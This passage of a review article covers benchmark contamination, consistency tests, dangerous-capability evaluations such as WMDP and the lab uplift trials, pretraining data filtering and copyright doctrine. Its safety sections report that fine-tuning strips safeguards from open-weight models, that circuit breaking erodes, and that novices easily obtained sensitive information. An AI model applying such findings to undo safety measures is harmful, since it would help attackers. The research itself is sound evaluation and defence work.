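| Benchmark and training material | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact duplicates | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR, same facts in a new story | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3 → 29.3 |
| MuSR, similar texts | 66.0 | – | 68.6 | 28.3 → 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic, exact duplicates | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
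| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact duplicates | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |
| MBPP, similar texts | 46.4 | – | 48.8 | 55.3 → 53.1 |

Training on exact duplicates of MBPP exercises produced the usual pattern of memorized answers. Accuracy rose 17 points on the half whose duplicates the model had seen and 2 points on the other half. A test like GSM1k would detect that pattern, but not the one with MuSR, where accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Since the model improved just as much on mysteries whose duplicates it had never seen, any other mysteries from the same generator would probably have helped as much as the duplicates did.

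Texts on similar subjects barely helped, so familiarity with the topic does not explain the gains. Some of the improvement may come from the worked solutions, because a better teacher model raised the scores further. The effect also varied between benchmarks: paraphrased logic puzzles had almost no effect on ZebraLogic accuracy, and combining paraphrasing with reordered clues and substituted words lowered it by nearly 9 points. However, ZebraLogic is a poor test case because half of it was already in Olmo 3's training data.

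A training set made up entirely of duplicates is unrealistic, so the researchers also tested a smaller share. In their search, about 40% of the 0.1% of texts closest to a given MBPP exercise were duplicates of it, or roughly 4 in every 10,000 texts. To match that rate, they took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes, Olmo 3 scored 11.4 points higher on the unseen mysteries than a version trained on the ordinary examples alone. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gained 9.9 and 11.4 points.

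Part of Olmo 3's gain over the comparison model arose because the comparison model got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. The rate of duplicates may also be too high for most benchmarks. The researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR mysteries in the data they searched, so they used the rate for beginners' programming exercises, which are far more common on the web than logic-based murder mysteries.

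### Gains that stop at the edge of a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain "shallow generalization" if it carries over to unseen questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. For instance, a model might learn how MuSR's generator tends to hide the decisive facts in a story, which would help with every MuSR mystery but perhaps not with any other detective story.

Such a model has generalized by the usual definition, because it isn't reciting anything and it passes a test on new questions from the same source. But its MuSR score is not a reliable measure of reasoning in general. This shallow generalization lies between recitation and understanding, and only a control from outside the benchmark can reveal it.

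The controls in this study were weak. The control for MuSR was True Detective, a collection of mystery puzzles on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, when random guessing gives about 24%. A score that close to chance may not have risen even if the model's reasoning had improved. The control for ZebraLogic was ARC-Challenge, which consists of school science questions rather than logic puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call the flat control scores weak evidence.

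MBPP had the most suitable control, HumanEval, a benchmark that also consists of short Python functions. The gain did carry over to HumanEval, where accuracy rose from 55% to 67%. Training on semantic duplicates may have taught the model some general programming, or the two benchmarks may be so alike that they test the same narrow skill. The experiment can't separate these explanations. A narrow skill carries over more easily to a control that closely resembles the benchmark, but if the control is very different, even a real improvement in ability may not show.

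The study gives good evidence that semantic duplicates are common, that word-matching filters miss them and that they can raise scores on unseen questions. Its evidence that the gains usually don't extend beyond the benchmark is much weaker. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend that developers report a control from the same field alongside every benchmark, and choose one on which the model scores well above chance.

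### Answering correctly every time

An average score can also hide inconsistency. A model that scores 97% may always fail the same few questions, or it may occasionally fail any of them. Kelly and colleagues at Google designed *Humanity's First Exam* to measure this inconsistency. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The questions are simple, such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. People who tried the originals answered 91% correctly.

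The researchers ran 18 models six times on every question. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and all five solved at least one version in every family. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get a whole family right, with four attempts at each of the four versions. The same five models averaged 86%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

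Much of that drop occurs because small errors, whatever their cause, add up over the sixteen answers a model must get right. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, had a 97.5% chance of answering a given question correctly four times in a row. If its failures on the four versions were unrelated, it would get a whole family right about 0.975⁴, or 90%, of the time. The actual figure was 92.4%.

Memorization does not appear to be the cause. It should make models do better on questions they have seen than on variants, but the researchers wrote the original questions themselves, and the models did about equally well on originals and variants. Among the twelve best models, four-attempt reliability differed by at most 4.5 points between the two. The models are also unlikely to have lacked a skill that the whole family required, because failure on one version was only weakly related to failure on the others.

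About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, for example by miscounting overlapping objects. Longer reasoning hardly helped with these. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its reliability on whole families from 67% to 70% for vision tasks, and from 55% to 97.5% for mathematical and algorithmic ones. Poor perception and careless slips seem to explain most of the inconsistency.

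One type of error does resemble memorization. In 8% of the wrong answers, or less than 1% of all answers in the exam, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle after the researchers had changed a crucial detail, or it accepted a false premise. These percentages are approximate because a language model classified the errors. Models in Xie and colleagues' study similarly failed knights-and-knaves puzzles after a small change.

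The exam does not measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly in the spring or summer of 2026. But nearly all the models in the final test came out later. They have published 112 of the questions and are keeping the other 432 private to prevent contamination.

### An enzyme system and an unpublished finding

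Benchmark designers can write new questions and keep them secret. When a model appears to make a scientific discovery, it is harder to establish that the model had not already seen the answer. A September 2026 dispute over an enzyme system shows why.

Anthropic announced that agents running its model Claude Mythos 5 had found a previously undescribed system in viruses that infect bacteria. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the team gave the agents a single brief to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for 21.5 hours without human input and filed 19 reports. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, one agent noted a repeating pattern it could see "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them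 with known systems and searched the scientific literature before reporting the pattern. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, but its function was unknown.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, responded that his team had already found the same system. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports him saying that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that he wondered whether Anthropic had learned from his conversations, and that he stopped using the model. Anthropic denied it, saying that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. Mestre later told CNN that he was not alleging deliberate copying, but thought it more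 likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Anthropic's best evidence is the record of the agents' work. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the transcripts show Claude recognizing the unusual repeats directly in the DNA. They also link this behavior to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Two groups searching similar databases could notice the same pattern independently.

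However, a transcript cannot rule out an influence from training. A model that had picked up a hint about these enzymes in training might be more likely to look in the right place, even if its notes never mentioned the hint. Ruling this out would require searching Claude's training data for the Copenhagen team's work, or repeating the search with a model known to have trained without it. Only Anthropic has the access to do either. The agent's literature search could not rule it out because the earlier work was unpublished.

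If Mestre's work never reached the model or the people directing it, the agents found the pattern independently, even though the Copenhagen team had found it earlier. Some biologists raised a different objection, that spotting an odd cluster of genes is the easy part and the real discovery is working out what it does.

### Learning a type of problem

Many people would object that training is meant to teach a model types of problems. A student who practices on old exam papers and then passes a new exam hasn't cheated. A programming model ought to have seen many programs that flatten a list, and a developer who deleted every semantic duplicate of the MBPP benchmark's problems would also delete much of what an introductory Python course teaches.

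Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a broader version of this objection. Some developers now try to include every common task in the training data, so that users rarely ask for anything unfamiliar, rather than aiming mainly for models that can handle unfamiliar tasks. If this works, it may not matter in practice whether the resulting abilities are shallow.

They accept the point but make two replies. First, a developer who follows this strategy should say so openly, because people usually interpret a test score by assuming that the training and test data are separate. Second, a model that only fills gaps between familiar problems, however well, may still fail on a problem outside them.

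How much this matters depends on what a customer uses the score for. Someone who needs short Python functions can mostly trust an MBPP score, provided that the model did not memorize the answers. But using the same score as evidence that the model can design a new kind of database assumes a generalization that MBPP doesn't test.

These findings also don't imply that current models can only solve familiar types of problem. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against using their work to debunk AI abilities, and describe benchmark gains as partly shallow rather than illusory. Among recent advances, Kelly and colleagues cite a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis from November 2026. Mathematicians had been unable to solve that problem for more than a century, so no training text could have contained a solution.

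## Testing for dangerous knowledge

Developers want models that can solve problems not solved in their training text, and safety evaluators worry about the same ability. A model that recites a page from a public textbook gives its user little, because the textbook was already available. But a model that combines facts from several fields, fills gaps in published instructions and works out why an experiment failed could replace an expert an attacker cannot hire.

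Safety evaluators want to know a model's uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it. So unlike privacy researchers and benchmark designers, they don't have to separate recall from inference.

Nobody can run a trial in which volunteers try to build a weapon, and even trials with harmless substitutes are slow and expensive. Evaluators therefore rely mostly on written tests and hope the scores predict uplift.

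### Questions that stand in for dangerous ones

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The early version had 4,157 questions and cost more than $200,000 to develop. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, lists 1,273 biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry questions in the version now in use.

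A public test about real weapons would help attackers, so the WMDP benchmark tests knowledge close to the dangerous kind: prerequisites, neighboring topics, and single components of larger tasks. The team removed questions that specialists flagged as too sensitive.

The team used 122 of the withheld biology questions to check whether the public ones are a good substitute. Two models, with 7 and 34 billion weights, scored about the same on both sets, and the scores still matched after the team suppressed the models' knowledge of the subject. This is useful evidence that scores on the public questions track more sensitive knowledge, although it comes from only two models. Both sets are multiple-choice, so the check can't show whether a high-scoring model would help anyone in practice.

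According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. High scores have also been common for years. In 2024, the two models already answered 65.5% and 76.3% of the biology questions correctly, so the test is now more useful for checking whether a developer has removed the knowledge than for ranking capable models.

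### Guessing the answer without the question

A model can do much better than chance on WMDP's biology questions without knowing any biology. Random guessing gives 25%, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gives 46%. People who write such tests often make the correct answer more detailed than the wrong ones.

This changes what a score means. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate g. Its score s is then

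s = k + (1 − k) × g, so k = (s − g) / (1 − g).

If a model scores 50% and guesses at random when it lacks the knowledge to answer, k is about 33%. If it picks the longest answer instead, k is only about 7%. This calculation is crude, because the shortcut may work better on some questions than on others, but it shows how a shortcut can make a model look dangerous when it lacks the relevant knowledge. A shortcut can also hide a safeguard's success, since a model that has lost the knowledge may keep the shortcut.

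To correct for this, O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models only the four answer choices for each question. They dropped every question that all three models still answered correctly, which left 868 of the 1,273. If the models had guessed independently and at random, all three would have been right on only about 20 questions, so the answer choices for most of the 405 dropped questions probably contained some clue. A stronger model may find clues in the remaining 868 that these three missed.

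They also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the answers side by side. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, adjusted it for length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. This removes more of the shortcuts because the model can't compare the options.

### Questions that call for laboratory experience

Knowing facts about viruses is different from knowing why an experiment with them has failed. Much of the second kind of knowledge is tacit, meaning that people pick it up through practice and rarely write it down. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025, is designed to measure this tacit knowledge. Practicing virologists contributed its 322 questions, many with pictures, about practical laboratory problems such as what to change after an unexpected result.

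Shortcuts are less of a problem with this test. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used a version in which each question comes with four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones and no others. Tossing a coin for each statement succeeds once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten.

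Virologists who could use the internet averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8%, better than 94% of the virologists. By August 2026, Anthropic had reported that its model Claude Fable 5 outperformed experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

A model may still answer correctly by recalling, for instance, an online discussion of the same failed experiment. Recall is less likely here than on WMDP's questions, but the test has no control that would distinguish recall from generalization. A model that only remembers known failures would be less useful to an attacker whose experiment fails in a new way.

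The virologists' low scores also suggest that the test measures something other than the ability to do the work. Most of them can presumably carry out experiments that they failed to troubleshoot on paper. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) sort laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Basic hands-on techniques take days with supervision or weeks without it, whereas learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers takes years. The Virology Capabilities Test mostly covers the skills that take years to learn, and it cannot test hands-on technique. Jia and colleagues argue that people who expect a lack of laboratory experience to stop attackers overestimate how long the basic skills take to learn.

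### Novices at a computer

A model's score doesn't measure how much the model would help an untrained person. Zhang, Knight and colleagues asked people with little biology experience to answer questions from eight sets of tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants with backgrounds such as English or philosophy alternated between tasks with language models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who could program, worked on longer tasks, each under only one of the two conditions.

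Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. But according to the commentary *Novice Uplift?*, accuracy was about 5% without models and 17% with them, so even the assisted novices got most questions wrong.

Models working alone often did better than novices who used them. The novices apparently didn't get the models' best answers, or didn't recognize them. A test of the model alone can therefore overstate what a novice will gain from it today, though the gap may shrink as people get better at using the models. Safeguards made little difference, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

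These tests all took place on a computer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, distinguishes such knowledge-based uplift from "real uplift", an improvement in what an unskilled person can do in a laboratory.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest public test of real uplift is a randomized trial by the research organization Active Site. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to work with language models and the internet, and 76 with the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

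The five tasks, which included measuring liquids and growing cells, together resembled the work of producing a virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and nobody could help them. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Blinded assessors decided who had succeeded.

Four people with access to models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without access (6.6%), a difference well within chance. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a considerable effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

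Other measurements suggested some benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group. The group with language models also got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models multiply success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* takes the result as some assurance that mid-2025 models did not have a large effect.

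The models had given bad advice, though many readers concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge had held the novices back. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. One task required participants to choose the right components from a collection before they assembled anything. In the group with models, the trial had counted 56 people as choosing correctly, of whom 12 (21%) went on to succeed. But many of the 56 had asked for several components, right and wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked. Among those 29, the success rate for the manual part was 41%.

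The participants who chose wrongly might have failed at the manual part anyway, so 41% is an upper estimate. Even so, in the recount, much of the failure occurred at a step that required no manual skill. A model could hardly have recited the answer, because the answer depended on the collection supplied in the trial. The participants needed a correct inference, which the 2025 models often got wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and also cope better with badly written prompts. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

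Repeating the trial would take a long time. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reports that the trial occupied four people for more than a year. Developers release several generations of models in that time. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. Trials with novices also leave out people who already have some training and may benefit more from a model.

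### When a test can no longer rule out danger

Developers have to decide on safeguards before such trials are finished. They mostly use tests to rule out danger, which fits Li and colleagues' view that only a low score is informative. When a model scores too high to rule out danger, developers treat it as possibly dangerous, even though they haven't shown that it is.

Anthropic said it added protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because, based on its evaluations, it could no longer rule out that the model could help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons. OpenAI reasoned similarly that year when it rated ChatGPT agent's biological and chemical capability as "High", although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

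Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with its strongest models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes them as one model in two configurations. Both have the same underlying knowledge and skill, but Fable 5.1, the one for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

### Training a model without the subject

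That kind of safeguard works only while the developer controls access to the model. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, and O'Brien and colleagues note that a few hundred more training steps are usually enough to undo its safeguards. They therefore tried to keep the model from learning the dangerous knowledge at all.

The researchers trained several models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on the full data, and the others on data from which the researchers had removed text about the kind of biology that WMDP covers. This is the same with-and-without comparison used to measure counterfactual memorization, but for a whole subject instead of a single document.

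A language model drew the filter's keywords from 24,453 specialist papers. The strictest version of the filter deleted every document containing at least two of the keywords, about 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for the final stage. A milder version used a small classifier to check whether the flagged documents from the final stage were really about the unwanted topics. This version deleted only 5.0% of the final-stage data, because the classifier cleared nearly half of what the keywords had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

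When the filtered models had to judge each answer separately, they did no better than chance on the biology questions. In the multiple-choice version they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but the effect of filtering was weaker. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not noticeably decline. The researchers left virology and medical genetics out of their measure of harmless biology because those subjects overlap so much with WMDP. The models may have lost useful knowledge in both.

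The researchers then trained the filtered models on specialist papers of the kind the filter had removed, for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood this for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after their original training. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly weakened one such safeguard, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes dangerous text. The same text had no effect on the filtered models because they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

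The 305 million tokens are only about 0.06% of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could easily train for more steps, but they think good training texts would be harder to obtain than computing power. Nobody has yet measured how much work it would take to assemble such texts for truly dangerous knowledge.

Filtering offered no protection when the information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and use a scientific text, even though they had lost the facts. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore look up much of what the filter removed. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defenses was effective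 when the models were both trained further and given relevant texts.

Later work suggests that filtering can be more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents reduced medical ability just as much and did less damage to other abilities. The method was more effective on larger models. On medical text, their largest filtered models did only about as well as unfiltered models trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation.

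### The unnamed city

A filter examines documents one at a time, but a model learns from all of them together. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can infer a fact that no single document contains.

Researchers invented a name for Paris, "City 50337", and further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of its distance and direction from known cities. Each statement reveals little, since the distance from one known city only places the hidden one somewhere on a circle around it. A second distance narrows this to two points at most, and a third usually decides between them. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away, so that a nearby city would not reveal the answer, and added small errors to the distances so that the model could not match them to memorized figures. The training data covered five hidden cities, with 5,045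 examples for each.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the model questions that had not appeared in its training examples. When asked which city the invented name stood for, it named the right one 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again. It could also answer questions about the city's country and typical food.

In other experiments, models trained on individual input-output pairs of a mathematical function could often write down its formula, and models trained on the results of coin tosses could tell to some extent how biased the coin was. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks where the researchers compared them. But the models often failed on more complicated patterns. Treutlein and colleagues also built data sets full of relevant clues, whereas clues to a real secret would be scattered among billions of irrelevant documents.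 They thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 could infer anything dangerous this way.

In a follow-up, Mikita Balesni and colleagues found a sharper limit. They taught models pairs of invented facts in separate documents, such as who a person's spouse is and where that spouse was born. When asked where the person's spouse was born, the models did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately, but they could answer if allowed to write out the steps. Models now routinely reason in writing before they answer, so this limit offers little reassurance about what a current model can infer during use.

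The unnamed-city result supports the warning by Bogen and colleagues that a model may still supply content that a developer has deleted from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues' findings do not contradict this. The researchers deleted a whole subject, which removed many of the clues along with the facts, and their models were too small and too briefly trained to be good at inferring what was missing. It is not yet known whether a much more capable model could reconstruct a filtered subject from what remains of chemistry, medicine and general biology.

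### Facts or assistance

The case for controlling which facts a model learns is strongest when the facts are precise and rare. O'Brien and colleagues point out that filtering toxic language has worked less well. They suggest this is because a model can produce rude text without any specialist knowledge, whereas it has to learn a technical detail from its training documents, usually a small share of them. A model that never learned the detail also has nothing to reveal when someone gets past its refusals. For example, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam, an open-weight model, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can try to train that behavior away. A developer who keeps the weights private could filter the knowledge out and still let trusted users' models look it up in a separate database.

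Critics can reply that most of these facts are public. Li and colleagues say that a person with little skill could find some of the biology in WMDP through routine searches. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a model with a search tool can find it too, but argue that the model then adds little, because the person could have searched without it. Their argument holds for simple facts but much less for troubleshooting, where the model also infers what the facts imply for a particular experiment.

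The laboratory trial supports the critics, since access to facts was not enough for most participants to complete the core tasks. The 76 people in the group without models could use the internet, including textbooks, papers and videos, for eight weeks, and 71 of them did not complete those tasks. The group with models did no better, but models at the time often reasoned badly about the materials at hand, and they have since improved at this.

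To control assistance, however, developers have to restrict an ability that doctors and biologists also want. Claude Fable 5 passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic conceded in August 2026 that this rerouting made it unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Filtering has a similar drawback, since a model that wasn't trained on the subject cannot help vaccine developers either.

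## Separating protected expression from free ideas in copyright

Copyright protects expression, the original form an author gives a work, and leaves the work's facts, ideas and methods for anyone to use. A model that explains a textbook's hazardous laboratory method in its own words may alarm a safety evaluator, but the textbook's publisher has no copyright claim. A US court therefore has to decide which parts of a work are expression before it can decide whether a model's output copies too much of that expression.

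### Account books and a secret marriage

In 1859 Charles Selden published a book that explained a new bookkeeping system and included blank forms for using it. W. C. M. Baker later sold account books with similar forms in a slightly different arrangement, and Selden's widow sued. In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), the Supreme Court sided with Baker. It held that Selden's copyright covered his explanation but not the system, because a monopoly on a method requires a patent. Since people needed forms like Selden's to use the system, they could use those too.

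Congress wrote the rule into section 102(b) of the Copyright Act of 1976. The section excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery" from protection, however the author describes it (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026, *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*).

The rule is harder to apply to fiction, where a plot is partly an idea and partly the author's expression. Judge Learned Hand addressed this problem in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930). In Anne Nichols's play *Abie's Irish Rose*, a Jewish man secretly marries an Irish Catholic woman, to the fury of both fathers. Universal had made a film about a Jewish and an Irish family whose children also marry in secret. Hand observed that leaving out more and more of what happens in a play produces increasingly general descriptions of it, until perhaps only a statement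 of its theme remains. At some point these descriptions become too general for anyone to own, but Hand thought nobody could ever fix that boundary. He ruled for Universal because the play and the film shared little more than a family quarrel, a marriage, a grandchild and a reconciliation.

### Three steps from a software case

*Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992) turned Hand's series into a procedure. A programmer who had moved from Computer Associates to Altai had copied his former employer's code into about 30% of an Altai program. When Altai's managers found out, they had eight other programmers rewrite those parts without access to the original. The appeals court then had to decide whether the rewritten program still copied too much of the original's structure. It used three steps:

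1. Abstraction: describe the original at several levels, from its exact text to its general purpose.
2. Filtration: at each level, set aside everything that copyright does not protect.
3. Comparison: check how much of the remainder the other work copied, and how important that part is to the original.

The rewritten program passed. Courts often word the test differently for novels and films, but there too they have to disregard the unprotected elements.

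A hypothetical short story, "The Tide Clerk", is still under copyright. It begins, "Ilse Varga wrote the sea down every morning, and on the ninth of March she wrote it down wrong." Ilse keeps the tide tables in a small harbor. To save her brother, who is landing a cargo for smugglers, she enters a false time for high water, and the customs boat runs aground. The harbor master, Pell, is a retired clockmaker who carries three watches, and he notices that her entry doesn't match any of them. He says nothing, but every year on the ninth of March he leaves a corrected tide table on her desk.

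A model trained on the story produces three outputs:

- Output A repeats the first 300 words exactly.
- Output B begins "Each dawn Ilse Varga entered the tides in her ledger. This time she put down a false hour." It continues with the brother, the customs boat, the three watches and the yearly table, but never shares five words in a row with the original.
- Output C is about a railway signalman in Argentina who falsifies a log to protect a friend. A colleague finds out and keeps quiet.

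The most detailed description of the story is its text. The sequence of scenes, with the characters and their habits, is less detailed. A more general description is that a clerk falsifies a tide table for her brother and her superior keeps the secret. An even more general one is that someone falsifies a record out of loyalty and a witness stays silent.

Filtration removes that last description because it is an idea. It also removes facts, such as how a sandbar blocks a harbor at low tide, and public domain material, such as a verse from a traditional sea shanty.

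Two other doctrines also exclude material from protection. Merger applies when an idea can be expressed in only one way, or in very few, so that a monopoly on the wording would become a monopoly on the idea. "High water 6:12 a.m." is an example. The doctrine of scènes à faire covers stock elements that a subject or genre more or less requires, so fog, gulls and smugglers who work at night would also be unprotected. According to Haviv and colleagues, courts decide which parts of a work are protected as of the time of the alleged infringement. Expression can lose protection once it becomes an industry standard, and a fictional character can gain protection as its author develops it.

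Comparison then gives these results:

| Output | What it shares with the story after filtration | Copies protected expression? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Wording, characters and plot | Yes |
| B | Characters and plot, in detail | Probably |
| C | Nothing | No |

Output A would fail the usual 50-token extraction test and Output B would pass it, although B takes more of the story.

### Copying and coincidence

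Even an exact match does not infringe unless the second author copied. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1936 that someone who composed Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" without ever having known it would be an author and could hold a copyright in the poem. Plaintiffs rarely have a witness to the copying, so they usually try to prove that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar. The copying need not be deliberate. In 1976 a court found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied "He's So Fine" when he wrote "My Sweet Lord".

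A plaintiff can show a model's access by proving that the work was in its training data. If the developer keeps the data secret, a membership test might help, but even the best of the methods compared in *OLMo-Detect* gives only weak evidence about any one text. Access is also broader than membership, because a model that was not trained on "The Tide Clerk" could have learned the plot and characters from a detailed review and then produced Output B.

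### Thin and thick protection

How similar an output must be to infringe depends on how much of the original remains after filtration. Haviv and colleagues explain that a work with little protected expression has thin protection, which covers only exact or nearly exact copies. For example, a model may give all the facts from a mostly factual news report in different words. Likewise, anyone may photograph a vodka bottle that someone else has photographed for an advertisement, but they may not copy that photograph.

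A novel with developed characters and an intricate plot has thick protection, so even a thorough rewording can infringe. Extraction tests that look for matching text miss such rewordings, though they suit thinly protected works reasonably well.

### Where copyright and memorization disagree

Suppose a model recites Susan's phone number. By most privacy researchers' measures, the model has memorized the number, but copyright doesn't protect the number. The Supreme Court decided a similar case in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991). Feist had copied listings from Rural's telephone directory, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted to catch copying. Feist still won, because the listings were facts and Rural had shown no originality in putting them in alphabetical order.

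Haviv and colleagues give other examples of memorization that is probably harmless under copyright law. Image generators have reproduced the plain mannequin that online shops use to display T-shirts, and the watermark of the photo agency Getty Images. The mannequin has arguably become generic, and the watermark is functional.

The opposite mismatch occurs with characters. Courts protect a sufficiently distinctive character separately from the stories and pictures in which it appears. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), an appeals court held that the Batmobile was a protected character and ruled against a man who sold replicas of it. The picture of Darth Vader's bicycle accident, which Cooper and Grimmelmann class as generalization, may still infringe because Vader is recognizable.

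Image generators can produce a copyrighted character even when the prompt doesn't name it. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, found that the prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes access to books and research, writes in its post *On Memorization* that Disney's lawsuit against the image generator Midjourney includes dozens of pictures of recognizable characters, such as Darth Vader and Princess Elsa.

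Counterfactual memorization would be low for every picture of Mario in the training data, as it is for a phone number that many pages repeat. A measure that discounts whatever is common would not help either, because it might treat Mario much like the phrase "I look forward to hearing from you". The law treats them differently, since a character can be famous and still be one company's original creation.

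### Counting copied plots and characters

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) built *CopyBench*, a benchmark that measures literal and non-literal copying from copyrighted novels. They tested for literal copying by giving models the beginning of a passage and comparing the continuation with the original text. For non-literal copying, they had models write stories from an opening based on a novel, then checked the stories for the novel's events and character names.

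Llama 3 8B copied literally in 0.2% of cases and non-literally in 2.3%, so a test that only looked for matching text would have missed most of its copying. With Llama 3 70B, literal copying rose to 10.5% and non-literal copying more than doubled. Among common countermeasures, training models to follow instructions could reduce literal copying but sometimes increased non-literal copying, and methods that intervene while a model is generating text mainly reduced literal copying.

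These percentages are not infringement rates, because the benchmark counts shared events and names without first filtering out elements that copyright doesn't protect. An event found in many novels could therefore count as copying. Haviv and colleagues recommend that developers treat such scores as a sign that a model needs attention. They suggest that evaluators also ask whether the similarity persists across varied prompts and whether similar outputs would arise without access to the original.

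### The ruling on Westlaw's headnotes

In September 2026 a US appeals court ruled for the first time on copying for AI training. The case, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, concerned headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. Editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service, write the headnotes. Westlaw claims no copyright in the opinions themselves.

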